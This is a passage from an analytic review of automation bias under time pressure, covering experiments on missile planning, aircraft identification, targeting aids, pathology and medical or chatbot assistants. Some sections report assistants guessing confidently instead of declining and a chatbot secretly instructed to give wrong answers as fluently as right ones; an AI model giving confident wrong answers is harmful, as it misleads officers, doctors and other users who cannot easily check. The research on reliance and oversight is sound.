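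Johnson's results suggest how a deadline might reduce disuse. In the low-stakes group, when a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, each additional standard deviation of decision time was associated with 42% lower odds of accepting the advice. People who thought for longer apparently found more reasons to stick with their mistake. But longer thought was also associated with roughly three times the odds of resisting wrong advice, so a deadline could replace disuse with misuse. In the high-stakes group, the association with rejecting good advice was much weaker, and the association with resisting wrong advice disappeared. Johnson also didn't set deadlines, so people chose how long to take and probably took longer over harder cases.

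Other evidence suggests that time pressure can increase disuse. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. It also made them less likely to keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The paper concludes that stressed participants relied more on the AI, but greater reliance would explain only the second result, since the first is an increase in disuse. It seems more likely that time pressure made people worse at judging when to switch. That would also fit *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which people used advice less accurately when they had less time.

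These studies used aids that gave advice on every case, so they provide little evidence about alarms that people have learned to distrust. Manzey and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing those. With five seconds to respond and no way to check, people treated alarms that were usually false very differently from alarms that were usually right, as prediction 4 implies. In the second experiment, people investigated even poor alarms when they could. But a deadline too short for checking would leave them, like people in the first experiment, with only the alarm's record to go on. On this reasoning, time pressure would increase the disuse of alarms with a bad record and reduce the disuse of those with a good one.

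That is still an inference, because Manzey and colleagues tested only one time limit, five seconds. They also kept each participant at a single base rate, so they did not test whether people can start believing within seconds an alarm they have learned to ignore, as an air-defence crew must when an attack begins after months of quiet watches. The student participants lost the same number of points for either kind of error, but a crew that fears a missed missile far more than a wasted response might act on a doubtful alarm even with no time to check it.

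There is even less evidence on whether a deadline stops people from consulting an aid at all. In Snyder and colleagues' joke-recommendation experiment, participants with a longer queue called up the algorithm's advice more often than those with a shorter one, but doing so took one click and could save them work. An aid that takes 15 of an officer's 20 seconds to consult is much less attractive, and none of these experiments included one like it.

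## What happens in simulated command tasks?

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did include an aid that people had to call up as a deadline approached, although it responded almost at once. This is one of a few experiments in which people plan missile strikes, assign vehicles or tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. These tasks are closer to command decisions than searching luggage or comparing faces. However, most participants were not trained crew members, and few researchers varied the time limit alone.

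### Calling up a plan with 90 seconds left

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, analysed how 16 people, mostly MIT students, matched cruise missiles on several ships to a list of missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants also had to put the most important missions first, and to prefer missiles that were likely to hit and whose ships were due back in port soonest. They could match the missiles by hand or call up a computer-generated plan. The plan always met the warhead and navigation requirements but was usually not the best possible, and the researchers told participants this.

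In one session, participants had five minutes without interruption. In another, they received new orders after three and a half minutes that reversed the missions' priorities, leaving them 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of calling the automation were about twice as high in the interrupted session (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The sessions did not differ significantly before the new orders arrived, so the extra calls probably came afterwards. Overall performance was not significantly worse in the interrupted session.

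This is at most weak evidence against prediction 5, that people in a hurry drop aids that take effort to call up. The new orders gave participants more work as well as less time. Participants given a fresh five minutes after the reversal might also have called the automation, because their old plan was no longer any good. The aid was also quick to consult, so the task wasn't a strong test of the prediction.

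Participants' accounts support the prediction better. Several said afterwards that they should have called the automation when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm, had heard that its plans were imperfect and felt they could do better by hand. Most of this second group said that getting to know the automation had not seemed worth the effort. This is an example of cognitive overhead, but it deterred them during an untimed training session, before the emergency.

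Boussemart and colleagues had the impression that the refusers suffered most from the reversal, but did not test this. At the other extreme, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer considered the automation's plan good enough. The participant with the best score in the interrupted session said he trusted the algorithm. He called it after the new orders arrived, then improved its plan by reassigning two missiles. Calls increased on average, but people differed widely, as they did in Lee and Moray's simulated juice plant.

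### Faster decisions and more options

Once missiles are in the air, an operator may have to redirect one to a target that has just appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that has started transmitting. The US Navy wanted this ability for a new version of its Tomahawk missile. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send.

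Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. They then worked from a printed table of missiles and targets, which gave the time left to redirect each candidate missile. In one of their two trials, the table also ranked three candidates, with darker circles marking better fits. Students marked their choice while classmates timed them with stopwatches, but the paper mentions no deadline.

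Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .222). For half of them, the trial with the ranking included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong. These students made more errors than those who received a correct recommendation (p = .024). They did not take significantly longer to decide, although noticing the conflict and trying to resolve it might have slowed them down.

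This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. The extra intelligence may have made the problem harder even for someone without a ranking, and Cummings and Guerlain do not report how unaided students did with the same information. They do cite a 2001 study of in-flight icing by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots with an aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. The statistical test is also doubtful because it is designed for paired observations, and each student apparently saw either a correct or an incorrect recommendation, not both.

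Cummings and Guerlain concede that their test does not establish cause and effect, but they removed the ranking from the next prototype, which would find the candidate missiles automatically and leave the choice entirely to the operator. This was cautious, as nobody yet had experience of controlling the weapon. But the ranking saved time without a detectable loss of accuracy overall, even though its recommendation was wrong for half the students, so a ranking that was wrong one time in twenty might well have been worth keeping.

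The paper numbers the levels of automation inconsistently, which makes the change look smaller than it was. It calls the plain table level 1 and the ranked table level 2. But on the ten-step scale it reprints, level 2 means listing all the options, and elsewhere the paper puts a recommendation of the best three missiles at level 4. Removing the ranking therefore removed recommendations altogether.

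In summer 2025, the US Air Force ran a trial called DASH 2, for "decision advantage sprint for human-machine teaming". Serving personnel and software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building and testing AI tools for managing battles, according to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone, Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes the recommendations as comparably accurate.

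*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL, 711th*, in the Dayton Daily News, reports more striking Air Force figures, apparently from a third trial that September. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. Machines made recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, and 97% of the best system's solutions were viable. However, this compares the best machine with typical human performance.

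These figures cover only the machines' output, so they don't show how often officers chose a bad option or rejected a good one. Having more options may also move the time pressure from devising plans to choosing between them. If a machine produces 60 options where a team would have thought of two, an officer needs ten minutes to look at each for ten seconds. Rejecting a good option does little harm when many others remain, so the main danger is that a hurried officer will accept a bad one without examining it.

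### The same task with less time

Two of the experiments changed the time limit but kept the task the same. In the vehicle-assignment study, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft), people used advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. According to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, one reason was that they detected fewer of the aid's errors. This supports the inferred part of prediction 3, that a deadline on a single job also reduces checking.

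Tatasciore and Loft also varied the aid's transparency, or how much it reveals about the basis for its advice. Higher transparency helped people use the advice more accurately, and they trusted the aid more and found it more usable. But it did not offset the harm from time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft take this as a sign that time pressure can affect how people process information even from a very transparent aid. Prediction 5 implies that hurried people leave explanations unread. This result is not enough to confirm it, because hurried people may also read an explanation and fail to take it in.

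Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely on an AI in moral decisions. They had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators who could attack a group of enemies or hold back. In some scenarios the right choice was clear, because an attack threatened no civilians or because it would do more harm than good. In the moral scenarios, attacking would kill enemies but might also harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks of trials and 4 seconds in others. They made some decisions alone and others after reviewing the scenario and then seeing an AI recommendation.

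Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the moral scenarios. Salatino and colleagues report no influence on these rates other than the type of scenario. Participants also rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. Their average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second limit and 70.8 with a 4-second limit. In the moral scenarios, the shorter limit reduced it from 73.8 to 70.3.

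Salatino and colleagues see the effect of time pressure on participants' sense of responsibility as support for the idea that hurry leads to over-reliance, but this support is weak because people can feel less responsible for a hurried decision without having followed any advice. The researchers don't report how often participants followed the AI. Attack rates can't show this, because the average would stay the same if the AI's advice led some participants to attack and an equal number not to. The moral scenarios also had no agreed right answer, so there is no basis for calling it misuse when participants followed the AI. In the clear scenarios, participants were right so often that advice couldn't have made much difference.

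Feeling less responsible may still affect later behaviour, since a similar feeling was associated with more errors in Skitka's flight simulator. It would be useful to know whether the Belgian officers who felt least responsible also checked least.

### Friend or foe?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested aircraft identification with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then identified ten more in either 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing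 and training" or was still going through it.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of these rounds. They switched about three to four percentage points more often in harder rounds, as prediction 1 would suggest. But Horowitz and Kahn made rounds harder by both shortening the time limit and making the aircraft less visible, and the harder rounds always came after the easier ones. The effect was about as large for human advice as for AI advice. The result shows that people change their minds more after advice when a task gets harder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure or show anything specific to AI advice.

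Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI, which they measured with a single index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and the well informed rely on it about as much as they should.

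The switching rates fit that account but cannot establish it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it was no better than chance. The best policy would have been to ignore it, but participants had no way of knowing this. They had identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, which is barely better than guessing. Under the strategy-graded standard, someone that inaccurate has good reason to follow a system described as extensively tested. The people at the top of the index switched least, but that would have been a mistake if the system had been as good as described.

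*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) also used random advice, and its participants changed their minds more readily. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates imagined directing a drone. They saw eight images, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanlike robot agree or disagree, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could process images but could make mistakes.

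When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1% on first answers and 53.8% after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen. Participants who reversed had been less confident in their first answers (49% on average) than those who did not (66%).

By a rough calculation, participants were somewhat better than chance at choosing when to switch answers. If their first answers were as accurate in these trials as overall, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. But the robot contradicted right answers about 2.6 times as often as wrong ones, because there were more right answers to contradict. To gain from switching, participants would have had to give up wrong answers at more than 2.6 times the rate at which they gave up right ones. They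 did so at about 1.4 times the rate.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI in life-or-death decisions. Judged by outcome, their participants did rely on the robot too much. But they received no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right, and their average confidence in their first answers was only 55%, so they had no good evidence that the robot was less accurate than they were. The experiment shows that a confident-sounding machine can be persuasive when people are unsure, but not that they would keep following it after seeing its record.

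Holbrook and colleagues showed the images only briefly but, as in the face-matching experiment, let participants take as long as they liked to decide, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of a deadline. They say that they wanted to create a sense of grave stakes, not to model how the military identifies targets. Their participants may have switched so often partly because they had only a memory to check the advice against. In the easier rounds of the aircraft survey, participants had a guide to the features that distinguished the two sides.

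### Do military personnel behave differently?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice identifications correct | 77% | 52% |
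| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switching when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switching when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The estimates for wrong advice adjust for practice accuracy, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, so the cadets' lower rate doesn't seem to come only from being better at identifying aircraft. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

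Cadets also took more notice of how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had better resolution, although the descriptions of testing in this experiment did not reflect any real difference in accuracy. The cadets made little distinction between human and AI advisers.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that people are much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the counts behind these percentages cast doubt on that conclusion. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 civilians each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds in total, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which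 the person and the AI agreed from the start.

If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice, and the figures of about 45% would greatly overstate disuse. The finding about wrong advice is more secure. Cadets' practice scores suggest that their first answers were more often right, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to switch to a wrong answer, yet they followed it less.

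Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the cadets did better because of their training. West Point teaches its students about AI and military technology, but it also selects them. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military, but that it showed a path forward.

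*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 military personnel in Israel in two experiments with a replica of an AI system that the military uses to recommend targets. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might be harmed (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

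This result fits the suggestion by Dzindolet and colleagues that people rely on machines less when the stakes are high. But approving fewer strikes on a machine's advice is disuse only if the machine is at least as good as the human analysts. People who prefer human sources may also still show automation bias, since someone reluctant to approve a strike may miss errors in a recommendation they do approve. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study with clear limitations, and he mentions no time limit.

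The setting may also have affected the answers. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether personnel behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. An officer who approves targets all day may be less careful than one answering a researcher's questions about a few strikes.

In other simulations, people seem to have largely ignored the aid. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes experiments in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without help from an AI that interpreted what was in view. The AI made no detectable difference to their choices. The researchers suggest that people may not always take such information into account, but the AI would also have made no difference if it only confirmed what participants could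 already see.

Officers' stated trust in AI is a poor guide to what they do. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at US war colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, a degree of human control and international oversight. The survey gives reason to doubt that officers defer to machines uncritically, but it measured attitudes, and attitudes did not predict the behavior of the aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues.

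### Can students stand in for trained crews?

Experiments with students are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Trained people also have limited attention, and the airline pilots in Layton's rerouting experiment accepted poor computer proposals. But how much an aid helps or harms depends on how well people do without it. Suppose an aircraft-identification aid is right 70% of the time. Always following it would be sensible for the civilians in the West Point comparison, whose practice accuracy was 52%. For the cadets, whose practice accuracy was 77%, it would be misuse because it would make them less accurate.

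Students also lack a crew's history with the aid. In the missile-planning experiment, participants did better in their second session than in their first, which suggests they were still learning the task when the new orders arrived. Boussemart and colleagues acknowledge that more practice would probably have prepared participants for such a change, and that trained Navy planners might behave differently. Practice could help by making the use of the aid automatic, although long use can also lead to complacency.

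Paper tasks also leave out much of the pressure of command decisions. Cummings and Guerlain justify their printed table by citing research in which paper prototypes produced similar usability results to computer ones. That research supports using paper to test whether people can understand a display. It is less relevant to decisions under pressure, because a printed sheet does not count down the minutes left to redirect a missile, and students in a classroom have no radio to answer or other missiles to watch.

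Participants in most of these experiments decided alone and were free to ignore the advice, but officers work under standing procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that these procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest testing this with teams in the laboratory. If an officer made an error by following such a procedure, it would look like misuse, but it would be closer to abuse, because the fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure.

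## Are the errors of AI assistants harder to catch than ordinary automation faults?

Most of the aids described so far gave short outputs, such as an alarm, a verdict on whether two faces matched or a ranking of three missiles. Assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose, can also summarise, explain and argue. Prediction 6 was that people are most likely to miss errors that show no visible sign, and that a deadline makes this worse. An assistant's wrong answers read much like its right ones, so its errors should be hard to catch.

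### Visible and invisible faults

An AI assistant's errors can be harder to catch than ordinary automation faults, which often have visible signs. When a radar loses power, its screen goes blank. When a fuel gauge sticks, its reading soon disagrees with the distance the aircraft has flown. Many systems also have a fault light. But if an assistant tells an officer that an approaching aircraft left a certain airfield forty minutes ago and is probably on a routine patrol, the grammar, tone and level of detail will be the same whether or not the airfield is right.

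| | Typical conventional fault | Typical error by an AI assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign at the time | Blank display, warning light or impossible reading | None; the answer is as fluent as a correct one |
| Means of checking | Another instrument on the same panel | A search through records or sensor data |
| Recurrence | Under the same conditions | On one attempt but perhaps not the next |
| Lesson for the operator | Which part to distrust | Little about the next question |

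Some ordinary automation faults are also hard to catch. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* overlooked a malfunction in the ship's conventional navigation system for at least a day. An AI assistant can also make an absurd mistake that anyone would notice. It is therefore more useful to compare errors that are easy to notice with errors that are hard to notice, and assistants probably differ from older aids in how many of their errors are hard to notice.

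The process-control experiment described earlier suggests that the difference matters, because wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy much more than the visible loss of their aid did.

### How often do assistants guess?

When an assistant says it doesn't know instead of guessing, the user can see that the answer is missing. *AA-Omniscience*, a test run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this on factual questions from several fields. Its "hallucination rate" is, among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share on which it guessed instead of declining. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

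These rates leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they don't show what share of its answers are wrong. The most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 68 questions in 100 right, guesses wrongly on half of the other 32, and declines to answer the rest. The user receives 84 answers, of which 16 (19%) are wrong. If a second model also gets 68 right but guesses on only 4% of the other 32, the user receives about 69 answers, of which about one (2%) is wrong. The second model knows no more than the first, but it is much safer to follow without checking. Officers would ask different questions from those on the test, so these shares are illustrations, not estimates for a command aid.

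Models can also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. An assistant that answers a particular question correctly on 95% of attempts will be right three times in a row only about 86% of the time, if the attempts are independent. An officer who tries out an assistant with one question and gets the right answer has therefore learned less than that success suggests.

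### Learning how far to trust an assistant

In Lee and See's theory, trust can rest on an aid's performance, on how it works or on what its designers built it to do. All three are harder to judge in a language model than in ordinary automation.

Operators can judge an aid by its performance only if they find out whether it was right. A pilot is likely to discover a faulty altimeter on the approach to the runway, but an officer who follows an assistant's advice to hold fire, and watches the aircraft turn away, may never learn whether it was hostile. The earlier equation for changes in trust assumes that the operator experiences the aid's failures. Without feedback, operators have no basis for adjusting their trust, and it may stay at its initial level.

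Even with prompt feedback, officers learn little about the reliability of an aid that rarely errs. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance. An officer who has checked 20 answers and found no mistakes can't confidently tell the two apart, although the second assistant makes twice as many errors.

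An update can then make that record obsolete. The two Gemini 4 models differ almost threefold in how often they guess, so experience with one is a poor basis for judging the other. If a supplier replaced one with the other without changing the display, the operators' trust would still reflect the old model.

Process and purpose are weak substitutes for performance as a basis for trust. Few officers could explain how a language model arrives at an answer, and a general-purpose assistant has no narrow purpose from which they could infer which questions to avoid. A fluent wrong answer also gives little cause for the unease that Lee and See count as an emotional route to distrust. Officers are left to rely on the assistant's reputation, which can't show whether a particular answer is right.

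### What a check costs

The students in Skitka's flight simulator could verify an instruction by glancing at a gauge. An officer might have to search a flight record or call another unit to verify an assistant's account of where an aircraft came from. If the assistant is wrong once in 20 answers and each check takes two minutes, finding one error takes an average of 40 minutes of checking. An officer with 20 seconds can't complete one check. Moray's objection that infrequent checking may be the best policy is therefore stronger here than it was for the gauges.

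People seem to defer more to an AI's output as it becomes harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Fluency may add to this effect, but the evidence is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

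In the clearest experiment in that review, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category label with no prose. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists had the image in front of them, but to check the label they had to interpret the image themselves, which was the task they wanted help with. Difficulty of checking may therefore matter more than fluency, but an experiment would have to vary the two separately to settle the question.

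### Puzzles with 30 seconds to answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the most direct test of a language model under a deadline. Participants solved adapted versions of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could open a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

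In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles without a time limit. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

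Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They argue that AI has become a third mode of human thought, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as no less influential than intuition and deliberation. The results don't require so large a claim, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and some people who followed it would have made the same mistakes alone. Deferring was also reasonable, since the chatbot was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone. People with access to it averaged about 51% across the two kinds of puzzle. Much of this surrender was therefore not misuse by the strategy-graded standard.

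Participants' confidence is better evidence that the errors were invisible. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong, though this comparison includes puzzles for which they didn't open it. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

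The second experiment, with 485 people, added a 30-second limit for some of them.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles for which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Correct advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline made people much worse at solving puzzles alone, but it didn't make them follow the chatbot more, which prediction 1 implies it should have. Some may have run out of time, since they had only 30 seconds to open the chatbot, ask the question, read the reply and type an answer. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so running out of time could explain why people followed correct advice less often.

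Shaw and Nave also pooled their experiments to examine puzzles on which people opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer. Under the deadline, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the deadline. In another 13.8%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong, so hurried people who suspected an error usually failed to correct it. In this analysis, the deadline raised the odds of following wrong advice rather than correcting it, but the estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). These figures also imply that hurried people followed 80% of wrong answers, compared with 72.3% in the other analysis, perhaps because Shaw and Nave treated unanswered puzzles differently in the two.

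Correct advice raised people's scores under the deadline but didn't reduce the deadline's effect. In the pooled data, the deadline lowered scores by 13.5 percentage points whether people worked alone or had a chatbot that was set to be right. The paper nevertheless concludes that accurate AI buffers people against time pressure.

Immediate feedback combined with payment helped more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants learned immediately whether each answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed slightly more of its correct ones (92.2% against 87.6%). In Lee and See's terms, their trust had better resolution. Because they received both feedback and payment, it is unclear which made the difference. They still followed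 more than half of the wrong answers.

### Doctors with a language model

Professionals trained in AI can still be misled by these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training. According to NEJM Clinician, each doctor worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

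Both groups in the trial had AI, so the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that the doctors would have done better alone. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the difference at 14 percentage points, from 84.9% in the control group, and wrongly attributes it to "AI exposure". A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals is more useful for comparing aided with unaided performance. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

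Doctors can also get too little from a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors, half of whom had access to a model as well as their usual resources. They had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have rejected good answers or asked questions that didn't draw out the model's best ones. Only rejecting good answers would be disuse by overruling.

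Later work has been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other studies suggesting larger benefits when doctors are also trained in AI. Conditions in its own experiment were closer to those in an operations room than in most medical trials, because doctors received the suggestions during a spoken consultation, while they were still gathering information. The experiment also showed a sign of over-reliance.

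### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) imposed a much shorter deadline on experts. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was an image-recognition system, not a language model, but its errors were similarly hard to see, because a wrong percentage looks like any other percentage. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

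The researchers measured reliance as how far a person moved from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. If someone first answers 20%, the AI suggests 40% and the final answer is 30%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = .017).

This supports prediction 1, but the measure ignores the direction of the change, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. If the final answer in the example were 10%, further from the AI's advice than the first answer, reliance would still be 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, and that alone could raise the measure. A statistical model that estimated the separate influence of each source gave a similar result. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's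 estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the participants' own first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More erratic first estimates might explain some of that change too.

The countdown didn't make people accept wrong advice more often. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often someone's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA testing, and then moved to the wrong side with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

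Overall, the AI reduced the average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points with the countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. The benefit appeared larger under time pressure, as prediction 2 implies for a good aid, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI may have done slight harm on the 25% threshold, where it led participants to correct 29 wrong judgements but abandon 38 right ones.

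### Do explanations expose errors?

A language model can give reasons for its advice, which might expose an error. Reasons help most when they make the advice easy to verify. Anyone who can see the bridge can check "Turn left, because the bridge ahead is closed." A paragraph on why a pattern of radio signals suggests hostile intent may sound convincing without making the advice any easier to check.

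*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* used explanations of the first kind. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens using rules shown on the screen. The AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it, which participants could check against the rules. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each alien but could exceed it.

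In the main experiment, with 316 people, those who saw the advice first followed 41% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations without a timer and 59% with one (p = .008). Easily checked explanations didn't prevent the increase. These people still scored higher than unaided people, by 74% to 51% with a timer and 77% to 66% without one. The AI alone scored 70%, more than hurried people working without it, and prediction 2 implies that such people should gain from following it.

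In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed periods, and the rise from 51% to 56% was not significant. Once people had experienced the timer, they kept working quickly without it, which would have reduced the difference between the timed and untimed periods. Rice and Keller's students similarly kept complying after a hurried first session.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* used explanations that were much harder to check. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, which people get right only about 55% of the time. A simple classifier labeled each review as genuine or fake, and one group also saw a justification written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could justify either label for the same review, so a justification was no evidence that the label was right.

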